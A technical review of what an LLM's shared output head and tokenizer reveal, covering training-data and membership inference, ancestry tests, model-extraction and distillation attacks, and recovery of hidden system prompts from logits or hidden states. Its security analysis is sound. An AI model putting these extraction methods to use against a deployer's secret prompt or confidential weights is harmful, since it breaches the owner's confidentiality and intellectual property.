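OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025 but described their training data only in general terms. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) measured the length of each row in the embedding matrix to try to learn more about that data.

About 936 tokens, mostly reserved tokens and bytes that do not occur in valid text, had very short rows. Finke concluded that these tokens had probably never appeared in training. Standard weight decay pulls unused weights toward zero during training. If the model was trained with it, Finke noted, anyone who knew the learning rate could estimate the number of training steps from how far these rows had shrunk.

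Among English tokens, the longest rows belonged to very common words and to words typical of reasoning about code. Among the other tokens, many of the longest rows belonged to phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. Finke had expected such rare tokens to have short rows and found no explanation for their length.

Finke next asked several gpt-oss and GPT-5 models to translate each of the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows, four times per model. A model receives a token as a number, not as characters, so it can translate the token only if it learned during training what the number stands for. The models recognized some of the phrases and failed on many others. Recognition correlated moderately (0.448) with the number of GitHub search results for a phrase. That could mean that OpenAI trained on GitHub pages, but Finke noted that those phrases may simply be more common across the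 internet.

The translations are much stronger evidence than the row lengths, which only helped Finke choose which tokens to ask about. A commenter on the post objected that many things affect the length of a row, and that the argument about shrinking rows assumes an untied model. gpt-oss meets that assumption because it has separate matrices, but this means Finke probably measured the input embedding, which a PEMA customer of an untied model would not receive. Such a customer could look for unusual rows in the output head instead, though nobody has shown that the same phrases would stand out there. A rotation would leave the row lengths unchanged, but multiplication by G or a row offset would change them.

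GPT-5's weights are secret, but it shares most of its vocabulary with gpt-oss, so Finke could use the open model's weights to list tokens to try on GPT-5. A company that shares one model's head may similarly reveal clues about its other models.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

A company may build its confidential model by fine-tuning an open one and not want its customers to know. A customer with the exact head could check by comparing it row by row with the heads of open models that have the same vocabulary. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, and many methods leave the head unchanged, so if the company had used one of these models, most rows would point in almost the same direction as the original's. Rows from separately trained models don't line up this way, as the comparison of the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B showed.

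The published tests of model ancestry mostly examine parts of the model other than the output head. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared seven of them on small GPT-2-style models with known ancestry. The descendants were made by fine-tuning a model, randomly changing its weights, removing 30% of them or rounding them to 8 bits. Each test was scored by its AUC, the probability that it rates a related pair as more similar than an unrelated pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three tests scored 1, including a plain cosine similarity between the two models' weights. A test that compared only the matrices' singular values scored 0.73. The comparison covered 45 pairs of models and included matrices from inside the transformer blocks, so the scores may not carry over to the head alone.

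Other tests need weights that a PEMA customer lacks. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and compares the pattern across layers. A customer in a U-shaped split has attention weights from only four blocks, probably too few for a useful pattern. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also assumes access to all the weights, and tries to distinguish models that share a base from those that only belong to the same series.

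A company may also merge several open models by averaging their weights. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, recover each parent model's proportion from small samples of the weights. In nearly all merging methods, each merged matrix is a weighted sum of the parents' matrices, so least squares finds the proportions. The same calculation should work on the head alone if the customer's list of candidates includes all the parents.

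With an imperfect copy of the head, comparing rows directly would fail even for a true descendant. The customer would first have to find the linear map that best turns the candidate's head into the recovered one. The remaining mismatch would be close to zero for a descendant with an unchanged head and much larger for an unrelated model, although the fit would make even unrelated models' rows look somewhat alike, as it did for the OLMo versions. Measuring the mismatch amounts to comparing the spaces that the two heads span, which is how investigators identify a model from its outputs.

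A company could defeat any of these head comparisons by training a new head, although some signs of the model's history might remain. Rakuten 7B's developers, for example, made this Japanese model by adding tokens to an existing model and training it further. When Land and Bartolo plotted their measures for each token, the added tokens formed a separate cluster. In such a case, a customer could tell from the head that someone had extended the vocabulary, even if they could not identify the original model.

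### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

A customer can learn about a company's data from the tokenizer, even without the head. Most language model tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most common neighbouring pair.

Suppose the training text contains "cat" six times, "car" five times and "bat" four times. The pair c–a occurs 11 times, a–t 10 times, a–r five times and b–a four times. BPE therefore joins c and a first, which adds "ca" to the vocabulary. When it counts again, "ca" is followed by t six times and by r five times, so the next two merges produce "cat" and "car". The tokenizer stores the merges in order and applies them in that order to new text, so it would split "cab" into "ca" and "b".

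If "bat" had occurred six times, a–t would have been the most common pair and the first merge would have been "at". The order of the merges therefore contains information about the text. Someone who knew the other two counts and saw that "ca" was the first merge could work out that "bat" occurred at most five times.

### Inferring the mix of languages and subjects

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use this idea to estimate how much of a tokenizer's training text was in each language or came from each kind of source. They first count pairs in sample texts of each kind. Imagine that these are the counts per 1,000 characters:

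| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| t and h | 8 | 2 |
| semicolon and line break | 0 | 10 |
| i and n | 4 | 4 |

Let a be the share of English. If the tokenizer merged t and h first, then 8a + 2(1 − a) must be at least 10(1 − a), so a is at least 0.5. If it merged the semicolon and line break second, then 10(1 − a) must be at least 4, so a is at most 0.6. Together, the two merges put the share of English between 50% and 60%.

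A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each one gives an inequality for every pair that it beat. With many categories, the condition at each step is

a_1 c_1(m) + … + a_n c_n(m) ≥ a_1 c_1(p) + … + a_n c_n(p)

where m is the pair that the tokenizer merged, p is any other pair, and c_i is the count in category i after all the earlier merges. The researchers' samples are not the actual training text, so no set of shares satisfies every inequality exactly. They use linear programming to find the shares that violate the inequalities least.

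The test of the method used 100 tokenizers per setting, each trained on a known mixture. The table converts the mean squared errors into typical errors per category, in percentage points. It also shows the better result from two simpler methods, one based on how efficiently the tokenizer compresses each kind of text and the other on how many of its tokens seem to belong to each kind.

| Mixture | Merge order | Best simpler method | Random guessing |
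|---|---|---|---|
| 5 human languages | 0.02 | 8.7 | 20 |
| 112 human languages | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 programming languages | 0.06 | 5.4 | 20 |
| 5 kinds of source, such as books and web pages | 1.3 | 14 | 20 |

These errors are very small, but the samples came from the same collections as the training text. When the researchers trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages and took their samples from Wikipedia, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7. An outsider studying a company's tokenizer works under conditions closer to those of the second test.

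They then applied the method to published tokenizers. They estimated that the training text was 99% English for GPT-2's tokenizer, 63% code for GPT-3.5's, 39% non-English for GPT-4o's, and 58% code for an early Claude tokenizer. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are a copy of GPT-3.5's, so a tokenizer can also reveal what a company borrowed. The 27,744 merges that Meta added came mostly from non-English text (48%) and code (30%).

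The estimates for languages and code agree well with what the companies have disclosed. The estimates for kinds of English text are less certain because the method is least accurate there. The estimated share of books is between 7% and 26% for every tokenizer in the study, including 15% for GPT-2, whose developers collected only web pages. Hayase and colleagues suggest that this collection may contain more copied books than its developers realized. Differences between the sample texts and the real training texts could also account for part of the GPT-2 estimate.

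A company could hide the merge order and still let customers use the tokenizer. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a BPE vocabulary can work without its merge list. But many tokenizers number their tokens in merge order, so the company would also have to shuffle the token numbers and reorder the rows of the head to match. A customer with the head could still estimate how common each token was in the model's training text, but probably not accurately enough to recover the exact merge order.

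### Testing whether a particular dataset was included

A customer or copyright holder may want to know whether a company trained on a particular website. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, tested whether a tokenizer can reveal this, using about 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites. They trained tokenizers on half of the sites and then tried to identify which sites they had used.

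The paper's most accurate method trains 96 more tokenizers, some with a given site and some without it. It finds tokens that appear only when the site is included, then checks how many of them are in the target tokenizer. The AUC was 0.693 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.771 for 200,000, the size of OpenAI's recent vocabularies. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unused sites, the method found about 35% of the used sites at the larger vocabulary size. Comparing the order of merges did no better than chance.

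Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why rare tokens matter more than order. A string becomes a token only if it occurs often enough in the training text. Common strings pass that threshold with or without the site, so their presence doesn't show whether the site was used. A rare string might pass it only because one site repeats it many times. Their method measures how much of a site's text consists of such rare tokens and compares the result with those from up to 20 additional tokenizers trained without the site's text. This raised the AUC at 200,000 tokens to 0.875. The share of used sites it found at a 1% false-alarm rate rose much less, to 37%, and was lower than Tong and colleagues' at the three smallest vocabulary sizes.

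Neither method uses the order of merges, so withholding the merge list would hide the mix of languages but not the identity of individual sources. Removing rare tokens helps only a little. When Jain and colleagues deleted every token that occurred fewer than 64 times in training, the attack's AUC at 200,000 tokens was still 0.768. At 80,000 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.750 to 0.822 after the deletion, perhaps because they had retuned the attack for the pruned vocabulary. They reduced the AUC to about 0.59 only by removing roughly 115,000 tokens, which would make the tokenizer much less efficient.

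Both papers assume that the attacker can collect text much like the company's and knows how the company trained its tokenizer. The results also cover whole websites, and larger ones are generally easier to detect. Even at an AUC of 0.875, a positive result for one site would be a reason to investigate further but would not be proof.

Individual tokens sometimes provide better evidence. OpenAI's tokenizers contain the token "davidjl", which Tong and colleagues trace to a Reddit username. Land and Bartolo could check the sources of StarCoder2's tokens because its developers published the tokenizer's training text. They traced several long tokens to a single document that repeated a nonsense word to show how long a variable name can be in Java, and several Swiss German tokens to one file of solutions to a word game. A single document can therefore add recognizable tokens to a vocabulary, but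 someone without the training text can usually only guess where a strange token came from.

### Tokenizer data and model data

These methods all reveal what text the tokenizer was trained on. Tong and colleagues treat this as a guide to the model's training data, and list five model families, including Gemini and DeepSeek, whose tokenizers were trained on the same data as the model. In other cases, the tokenizer's text differs considerably from the model's. Meta reported that 4.5% of LLaMA's training data was books and 67% came from a large web crawl. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer's text was 23% books and only 11% English web pages, and suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. The difference could be even greater for a borrowed tokenizer, since the text may have belonged to another company.

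The head can help a customer distinguish the tokenizer's training text from the model's. If the tokenizer has a token for an unusual phrase but the token's row in the head looks untrained, the phrase was probably common in the tokenizer's text and almost absent from the model's. A customer can't see this difference from the tokenizer alone, so sharing both reveals more about the training data than sharing either one.

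### Published and unpublished tokenizers

For many models, giving the tokenizer to a customer reveals nothing new because it is already public. Companies charge by the token, and several publish their tokenizers so that customers can check the bill. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation describes a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, which extends GPT-4o's and is available in a public software library. Google, Meta, NVIDIA and DeepSeek have also published tokenizers.

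Anthropic published a tokenizer for its early Claude models but not for Claude 3. Soon after Claude 3 came out, *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, by Rando and Tramèr, showed how to reconstruct part of its tokenizer. They asked Claude to repeat a text and recorded the network traffic as the response arrived one token at a time, which let them see where each token ended. The method finds only tokens that appear in the texts tried, and it doesn't directly reveal the order of the merges. It could be enough to check for distinctive tokens from a particular source, but estimating the mix of languages would be much harder.

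A reconstruction also goes out of date when the company changes its tokenizer. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, reports that Anthropic changed its tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7, which splits the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Willison's tool uses Anthropic's token-counting service, which a customer could also use to check whether a string is a single token, though testing a whole vocabulary would take very many requests.

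Even without access to a closed model's tokenizer, an outsider may find signs of the model's origin by asking it to repeat strange strings. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are barely trained in Llama 2. This is consistent with a leaked early version of the model, which appeared to derive from Llama 2 70B. The failures don't prove that the model derives from Llama 2, because separately trained models with the same tokenizer often share some barely trained tokens.

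A company that has kept its tokenizer secret would therefore reveal something new by sharing it with a PEMA customer, even if the customer trained its own head using the company's vocabulary.

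## Whether the head helps an attacker copy the rest of the model

A competitor can copy a model's abilities without having its exact weights, by sending it thousands of prompts, recording the answers and training another model to respond the same way. This process, called distillation, needs only the text that a chat service returns. A PEMA customer also has the hidden states and the output head, and both could make a copy easier to make or more faithful.

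### What the head adds to the training signal

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A copier who sees only text learns which token the model chose, y, and trains the copy to minimize −log q_y, where q is the copy's own list of probabilities. A copier who sees the model's full list, p, can minimize this instead:

L = −(p_1 log q_1 + p_2 log q_2 + … + p_v log q_v)

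If the model samples its text from p, the two losses are equal on average, so with unlimited text both copiers would aim for the same copy. The full list removes the sampling noise. From samples alone, a copier would need about 800 draws at the same position to estimate the 0.09 to within 0.01, though it needs fewer in practice because a copy learns from many similar passages at once. But if the service always returns the most probable token, repeating a request never reveals how likely the other two tokens were. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same advantage, noting that logits carry contextual information beyond the chosen token.

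A PEMA customer receives no probabilities while it collects training data, but it can use the head to compute them as softmax(Wh). With OPT-1.3B, it can turn a million stored hidden states into a million full lists of 50,272 probabilities without sending another request. It could train a copy of the model to match these probabilities, or train the copy to reproduce the hidden states directly and use the owner's head as its last layer. Either way, the copy still has to learn everything below the head, which is about 92% of OPT-1.3B's parameters.

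The hidden states would be valuable to a customer trying to copy the model, even without the head. The customer could train the copy to match the hidden states, then train a new last layer on the predicted tokens. Having the head makes the second step unnecessary and supplies accurate rows for rare tokens, about which the predicted tokens provide very little information.

Measuring how much the head helps an attacker would require copying one model several times with the same prompts, using text, full probabilities, and hidden states with and without the head. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the closest test. The attacker had all of Llama2-70B except its last transformer block and trained a replacement for that block. The copy kept 78.1% of the original's benchmark scores when the replacement was trained on the complete model's output, and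 77.4% when it was trained on the missing block's own output vectors. The vectors gave no advantage, but with only one of 80 blocks missing, the ordinary output may already have been enough.

In *Clone What You Can’t Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) combine both kinds of theft. They first reconstruct the output head from the highest logits, using fewer than 10,000 queries and a singular value decomposition, and then distill the rest of the model into smaller models. This shows how an attacker might use the head, but measuring how much it helps would require training a second copy on the same queries without it.

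### Tests that hide some blocks and disclose the rest

Huang and colleagues studied a setting in which customers, such as hospitals, want to run a vendor's confidential model on their own machines. The vendor locks a few blocks inside secure hardware and leaves the others exposed. The attacker knows the design of the whole model and the weights of the exposed blocks, and can query the model. The attacker replaces the locked blocks with randomly initialized blocks of the same design, then trains the resulting model to imitate the original.

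The basic attack used 51,000 examples, split evenly between exam questions and general instructions. The table shows the copy's score as a share of the original's, averaged over a wide range of benchmarks.

| Model | Last block hidden | One or two early blocks hidden | All blocks hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
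| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

A copy that keeps 22% of the original model's score is unusable. With early blocks hidden, the copy of Llama2-70B kept 62.6% of the score on PIQA, but guessing earns half the points there because each question has two possible answers. The copy kept almost none of the score on GSM8K, a set of math problems that require a written answer.

More data helped only when the hidden block was at the end. With 500,000 examples, the copy's score for Llama2-7B rose from 86.5% to 96.9% when the last block was hidden, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% when an early block was hidden. Huang and colleagues also tested each position for the hidden block in Llama2-7B. The copy's score stayed near 20% for positions before about the fourteenth of the 32 blocks and was higher for later positions.

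They attribute this to every later block depending on what the early ones produce. They prove a version of this for an idealized model with infinitely many attention-only blocks. If someone replaces an early enough block with one whose weights are effectively random, the model's output almost always points in the same direction for every token. Replacing a late block doesn't necessarily have this effect. The proof treats the attacker's trained weights as random draws, so it is more useful for describing a failed copy than for explaining why training must fail.

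These results suggest that the head alone would help little in rebuilding the blocks below it. The attacker who lacked only the early blocks had more than 90% of the model's weights and still did no better than one who had none. A PEMA customer has only 8% of the weights of OPT-1.3B, or 2% of those of LLaMA-7B. A client in the U-shaped split of LLaMA2-7B has the first two and last two blocks but lacks the 28 in between, which include most of the positions that were hardest to replace.

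This conclusion calls for caution because Huang and colleagues never tested an attacker who had only the head, and their attacker seems weak. It failed to replace Llama2-70B's early blocks even when it could train on those blocks' own output vectors (22.4%), which ought to make the task much easier. When all the blocks were hidden, it trained a language model from random weights on 51,000 examples, which no serious competitor would do. The early-block pattern also did not hold for OPT-350M, a small relative of the OPT models in the PEMA experiments. Hiding the middle blocks of OPT-350M gave the most protection.

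### Why the attacker's starting point matters

An earlier study of image classifiers found that hiding early layers gave almost no protection. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, attacked five schemes for running part of a model inside secure hardware, using four image collections. Their attacker was limited to fewer than one query per 100 training images and received only the predicted label.

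Copies made with the last layer hidden were on average 3.92 times as accurate as copies made with the whole model hidden. The ratio was 4.03 with the first four layers hidden and 4.28 with nothing hidden. In one test on CIFAR10, which has ten kinds of image, the exposed model scored 95.9%. The copy scored 93.9% with the first four layers hidden, 87.6% with the last layer hidden and 19.9% with everything hidden.

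The two studies probably disagree about early layers because their attackers started from different weights. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the owner had built the private model by training a public one further. Their attacker downloaded the public model and used its layers in place of the hidden ones, so the attacker's starting weights were probably already close to correct. Huang and colleagues' attacker started the hidden blocks from random weights.

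The output head could indirectly help the customer copy the model. If comparing it with the heads of open models shows that the confidential model was derived from one of them, the customer could download that model's blocks and train only the difference. The head might then save the customer more work than its size suggests, though nobody has tested the two steps together. Offsite-tuning provides a good starting point more directly, because it gives the customer a smaller working version of the model.

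Other research calculates the weights inside a block instead of imitating the block. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked the small neural network in each transformer block. They fed it vectors of their choice, measured how its output curved as they changed the input slightly, and used those measurements to work out the directions of its first layer's weights.

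On image transformers, 8,193 queries recovered those directions with an average cosine similarity above 0.91. The researchers then fixed the directions and trained the network's remaining weights. With this substitute, the model gave the same label as the original for over 92% of images. A PEMA customer cannot do this, because it chooses text, not the vectors that enter a block, and sees only the result after the last block. A U-shaped client chooses the vectors it sends to the server, but they pass through 28 blocks before anything comes back. The number of queries also grows with the square of the width, so the same measurement would take about 8.4 million queries at OPT-1.3B's width of 2,048.

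### A public encoder with a private head

*Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for classifying private images that divides a model the opposite way from PEMA. The user runs a public, pretrained image network, called the encoder, on their own computer, then encrypts the resulting vector and sends it to the company. The company applies a small private head without decrypting the vector. The researchers asked whether having the exact encoder makes the private head easier to copy.

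In one experiment, an attacker used 6,400 queries to send ordinary photographs to a classifier with 101 categories, then trained a copy on the class probabilities it returned. The original classifier's accuracy was 95.48%.

| What the attacker did with the public parts | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Started from the public network and trained everything | 85.71% |
| Kept the public network fixed and trained the rest | 83.38% |
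| Kept the exact encoder fixed and trained only the head | 55.81% |

Having the encoder didn't make the attacker worse off, because an attacker can always ignore it, as the most successful one did. The low score comes from freezing those parts, which left the attacker with fewer weights to adjust. The experiment shows only that this way of using the encoder didn't work, and Wei and colleagues limit their claim to the attacks they tried.

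In two of their other tests, disclosure did help the attacker. In one, they replaced Gecko's encoder, which combines features from many layers, with one that used only the final layer's features. Copies of that system were 19 to 27 percentage points more accurate with 200 to 5,000 queries. In the other, they hid some neurons in the first two layers of a private model and exposed everything else. At 5,000 queries, this raised the copy's accuracy by 43 to 44 points compared with hiding the whole model.

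This is only indirect evidence about a language model's head. Gecko's encoder is public and was never trained on the company's task, so exposing it reveals nothing about the company's private weights. PEMA's head comes from the confidential model, so the partial-exposure test is a closer comparison, although it exposed far more of the model than a head. A Gecko attacker also has to learn only a small head, while a PEMA customer would have to learn a deep stack of blocks. Gecko's tests cover only image and audio classifiers, and Wei and colleagues leave transformers and models that generate text to future work.

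### Recovering a hidden prompt

Companies often put secret instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. To recover such hidden text, Nazir and colleagues compress the model's log-probabilities at each step of its answer into one vector of about d numbers. They feed the sequence of vectors to a second, smaller language model they trained to write out the prompt.

Reading several steps works better than reading one because a model tends to repeat or paraphrase its prompt as it answers, and some words of the prompt affect only later parts of the answer. Against Llama 2 Chat, reading one step recovered 24.3% of general instructions exactly, and reading 64 steps recovered 51.1%. The table shows the share of prompts that the method recovered word for word.

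| Kind of prompt | Llama 2 Chat, best earlier method | Llama 2 Chat, Nazir and colleagues | Llama 3 Instruct, Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 23.4% | 51.1% | 32.6% |
| Requests for code | 16.9% | 60.5% | 21.6% |
| Conversations | 6.6% | 13.0% | 5.1% |

The tests on Llama 3 used only 32 steps, but Llama 2 Chat was easier to attack even with 32 steps. The researchers suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety training makes it less likely to repeat its prompt.

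Real system prompts were much harder to recover. On two collections, the overlap between recovered and true words was 38% and 34%. It rose to 51% and 44% after the researchers adapted the attack with 50 examples from each collection. That may be enough to reveal a system prompt's topic, but not its wording.

A PEMA customer doesn't need to collect log-probabilities for this attack, because it receives the hidden states themselves, which carry at least as much information. The customer would have more difficulty training the attack. Nazir and colleagues trained theirs on the target model's answers to about two million known prompts. If the model owner adds the same secret instructions to every request, the customer never sees the model answer a known prompt without them.

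The customer could instead train the attack on an open model and transfer it. The transfer method needs the confidential model's log-probabilities, which the customer can compute from the hidden states using the head. However, the attack transferred poorly. Word overlap on general instructions fell from 84% on the original model to 47% on a larger model from the same family and 38% on Mistral 7B. An earlier method that uses only text reached 61% on Mistral 7B. The hidden states are therefore the main risk to a system prompt, and the head adds little.

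### How much the head matters to a copier

One view is that the head hardly matters, because competitors can already copy a model using the text it generates. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) cites an NBC News report in which Google said that attackers had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone its Gemini chatbot. The number of prompts does not show how good any resulting copy was, but it suggests that some competitors consider ordinary answers worth collecting on a large scale.

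Researchers now study text-only copying as a separate threat. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six such attacks, most with 1,000 queries and some with up to 10,000. Each attack trains Llama-3.1-8B to imitate Llama-3.3-70B without access to any probabilities or hidden states. The copy starts as a capable open model, which is more realistic than starting from random weights. The best attack depends on whether one measures the copy's ability or how closely it matches the original.

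Copies made from text can still miss important behaviour. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes copying a medical model through its answers to harmless questions, and reports that the copy's safety behaviour collapsed. This may not matter to someone who wants only the medical knowledge. Full probabilities might preserve more of the original's behaviour on the same prompts, but they could not show how it responds to harmful questions if the prompts included only harmless ones.

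A PEMA customer also collects a lot of data by following the protocol. At 30 tokens per sentence, a million stored pairs come from about 33,000 prompts, a third of the number Google reported, and the customer has a hidden state for every token. But the prompts all concern the customer's own task. A copy trained on them might translate well and do little else, so the narrow range of prompts probably limits a curious customer more than lacking the head would.

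An owner who withholds the head may still reveal facts about the model's design, such as its size. Ellis and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that the restrictions on current interfaces do not fully hide a model's architecture.

The opposing view is that the head removes some of the attacker's uncertainty with almost no effort and makes other attacks stronger. Zhao and colleagues argue that recovering key components can enable targeted attacks even without the rest of the model. For example, *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) builds a test of whether a particular text was in the training data, using only what an attacker can learn by stealing an output head.

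The test relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the head, (p − y)hᵀ, which describes how training on that text would change W. An attacker with a reconstructed head can compute this gradient only up to an unknown matrix. A PEMA customer has h and can compute p from W, so it can compute the gradient exactly. For a model owner with confidential training data, this may be a more serious consequence of sharing the head than any help the head gives an attacker in copying the rest of the model.

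Whether the head helps an attacker make a better copy is largely untested. Hidden states gave no measurable benefit in the one comparison with ordinary output, so there is little reason so far to expect a large gain from the head. The strongest exception is a confidential model derived from an open one, because the head could help the customer identify the open model and download its weights for free.

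## Private heads and adaptation through a shared vocabulary

A data owner may be able to train its own head, knowing only the model owner's tokenizer, instead of using the model owner's head. Kim and colleagues suggest this but leave it to future work, and nobody appears to have published a test since. Still, the construction is simple enough to work out in detail, and related experiments give some idea of how well it might perform.

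### Building a head from the tokenizer

The tokenizer tells the data owner how many tokens there are (v) and which number stands for each one. The data owner creates a matrix H with one row per token, in the same order, and fills it with small random values. It then trains H on the pairs it has already stored, each of which holds a hidden state h and the number of the correct next token, y. For each pair it computes p = softmax(Hh) and adjusts H to reduce

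L = −log p_y

This is PEMA's prediction loss with H in place of W. The row order matters because PEMA later mixes the add-on's probabilities with the original model's, token by token.

Kim and colleagues describe a head, H, that takes the add-on's output, BAh, as input, so it would have v × d entries, like W. B is unnecessary in this design because the data owner can merge it with H into one smaller v × r matrix and train that directly on Ah. The merged matrix can produce exactly the same predictions. For OPT-1.3B, they report that the add-on needs 4.19 million extra operations per token, which implies r = 512. The table uses that value and leaves out the matrix R, which the data owner drops after training.

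| Design for OPT-1.3B | Numbers to train | Fixed numbers the data owner also holds |
|---|---|---|
| PEMA with the model owner's head | 2.1 million | 103 million |
| New v-by-d head on h | 103 million | None |
| New v-by-r head on Ah | 26.8 million | None |

Memory is not a serious obstacle. Adam, a common training algorithm, stores four values for each trained number (the number itself, its gradient and two running averages). At four bytes per value, the full head needs about 1.6 GB and the smaller one about 0.4 GB. PEMA used 478 MB with the shared head, which is about what the smaller private head needs.

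Both designs are short of data. A million stored pairs have to determine 103 million parameters in one and 27 million in the other, while PEMA's add-on has only 2 million parameters.

### Tokens missing from the fine-tuning data

Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens and the data owner has 100 stored pairs. For simplicity, suppose also that every pair has the same hidden state h and that H starts at zero. Each token then starts with a probability of 0.2, which corresponds to 20 expected occurrences. The first training step adds a multiple of h to each token's row, and that multiple is proportional to the token's actual number of occurrences minus 20.

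| Token | Occurrences | First change to its row | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +40 | 0.60 |
| B | 30 | +10 | 0.30 |
| C | 9 | −11 | 0.09 |
| D | 1 | −19 | 0.01 |
| E | 0 | −20 | Falls toward 0 |

The data don't justify ruling out E so firmly. If its true probability were 0.01, it would be missing from 100 pairs about 37% of the time. D occurred once, and its row initially points in almost the same direction as E's.

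The problem is worse with real hidden states because they differ from one another. Training fits a common token's row to the contexts where that token belongs. It only pushes E's row away from the hidden states in the data, so the row contains no information about where E belongs. The same happens to every other token absent from the data, so their rows end up alike. Land and Bartolo used this pattern to find barely trained tokens.

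For OPT-1.3B, a million pairs average about 20 per vocabulary token, but common words and punctuation would account for most of them. If a customer's translations never mention a city, the customer's private head will be almost unable to write that city's name, even when the hidden state clearly indicates it. The model owner's head has far fewer gaps because it learned from much more text. PEMA's mixing step would reduce this problem, since a token the add-on rules out still keeps 51% of its probability under the original model when the add-on's share is 0.49.

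### Retraining a head on a frozen model

Private heads are already standard for tasks with few possible answers. In *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024), a client receives vectors from a hosted model and trains a small linear layer on them to predict its own labels. To classify sentiment as positive or negative, that layer needs at most two rows. With a million training examples, each row would get about half a million examples, compared with 20 per row in a vocabulary-sized head.

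The closest evidence for large heads comes from projects that changed a model's tokenizer and had to train new rows. In *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*, Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a new 32,000-token tokenizer. In one experiment, they froze the transformer blocks and trained only the input embedding and the output layer. After 500 billion tokens of training, the model solved 17.8% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 22.2% when they trained all the weights. Freezing the blocks for only the first 100 billion tokens gave 21.3%.

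Dagan and colleagues concluded that freezing was an ineffective way to adapt a model to a new tokenizer. Part of the gap may instead be due to the 500 billion tokens of training that the frozen blocks missed. Even so, the new matrices and old blocks together reached 80% of the full score. The researchers found that a new tokenizer did little harm when all the weights could change and training lasted at least 50 billion tokens.

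In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) nearly doubled the vocabulary of a tied model with 8 billion parameters. They copied the rows of 63,151 existing tokens and started each of the 61,866 new tokens with the average of the rows for the shorter tokens that spell it. This lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 44.7 to 38.9. Training only the new rows on 600 billion tokens brought the score back to 43.7. Training all the weights on a further 400 billion tokens raised it to 48.3, although the researchers think the extra training may explain the gain over the original.

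In another experiment, every row was trained, including the copied ones, while the blocks stayed frozen. The model then lost much of its ability to write.

| Test | Trained new rows only | Trained all rows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| MATH500 (written solutions to math problems) | 49.4 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval+ (writing short programs) | 43.9 | 1.8 |
| Outputs without repetitive loops | 92% | 19% |

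Smith and colleagues think the copied rows already fitted the frozen blocks and that training made them fit worse. Their matrix was also the input embedding, which a PEMA customer never changes, so a private head might avoid this failure. The experiment still shows that a customer who tests a private head only with multiple-choice questions could miss severe damage to the generated text.

A PEMA customer's task is easier than these in that the tokenizer and the model's inputs stay the same, and the customer needs good results on only one kind of text. But the customer starts from random rows and has about a million pairs instead of hundreds of billions of tokens. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) cites a finding that larger additions to a vocabulary need longer training, and a private head replaces every row. These tasks differ too much from the customer's to predict how much quality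 a private head would lose.

### Starting from an open model

Better starting rows would reduce the need for data. Researchers who replace tokenizers have developed several ways to get them, but most require weights that a PEMA customer doesn't have. *ReTok* (2024) copies the model's rows for tokens that both vocabularies share and averages existing rows for the others. It then trains the embedding and head with the blocks frozen. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) trains new input embeddings so that the model's attention layers produce nearly the same results as with the old tokenizer. A tied model can then use those embeddings as its head.

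*Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024) trains a second network to predict the embeddings a model would need for a new tokenizer. The predicted embeddings close much of the quality gap without further training, and training on fewer than a billion tokens closes more of it. A network trained for a base model also works for fine-tuned versions of it. A customer who discovered that the confidential model came from an open one could use this method, but could also simply start from the open model's own head.

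*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) comes closer to what a customer needs, because its method takes information from a separate "donor" model. If the donor's vector for a new token is roughly 0.6 times its vector for "river" plus 0.4 times its vector for "bank", the method combines the original model's "river" and "bank" rows in the same proportions to make the new token's row. A customer could train the rows of common tokens on its stored pairs, then use an open model's head to fill in the rare ones.

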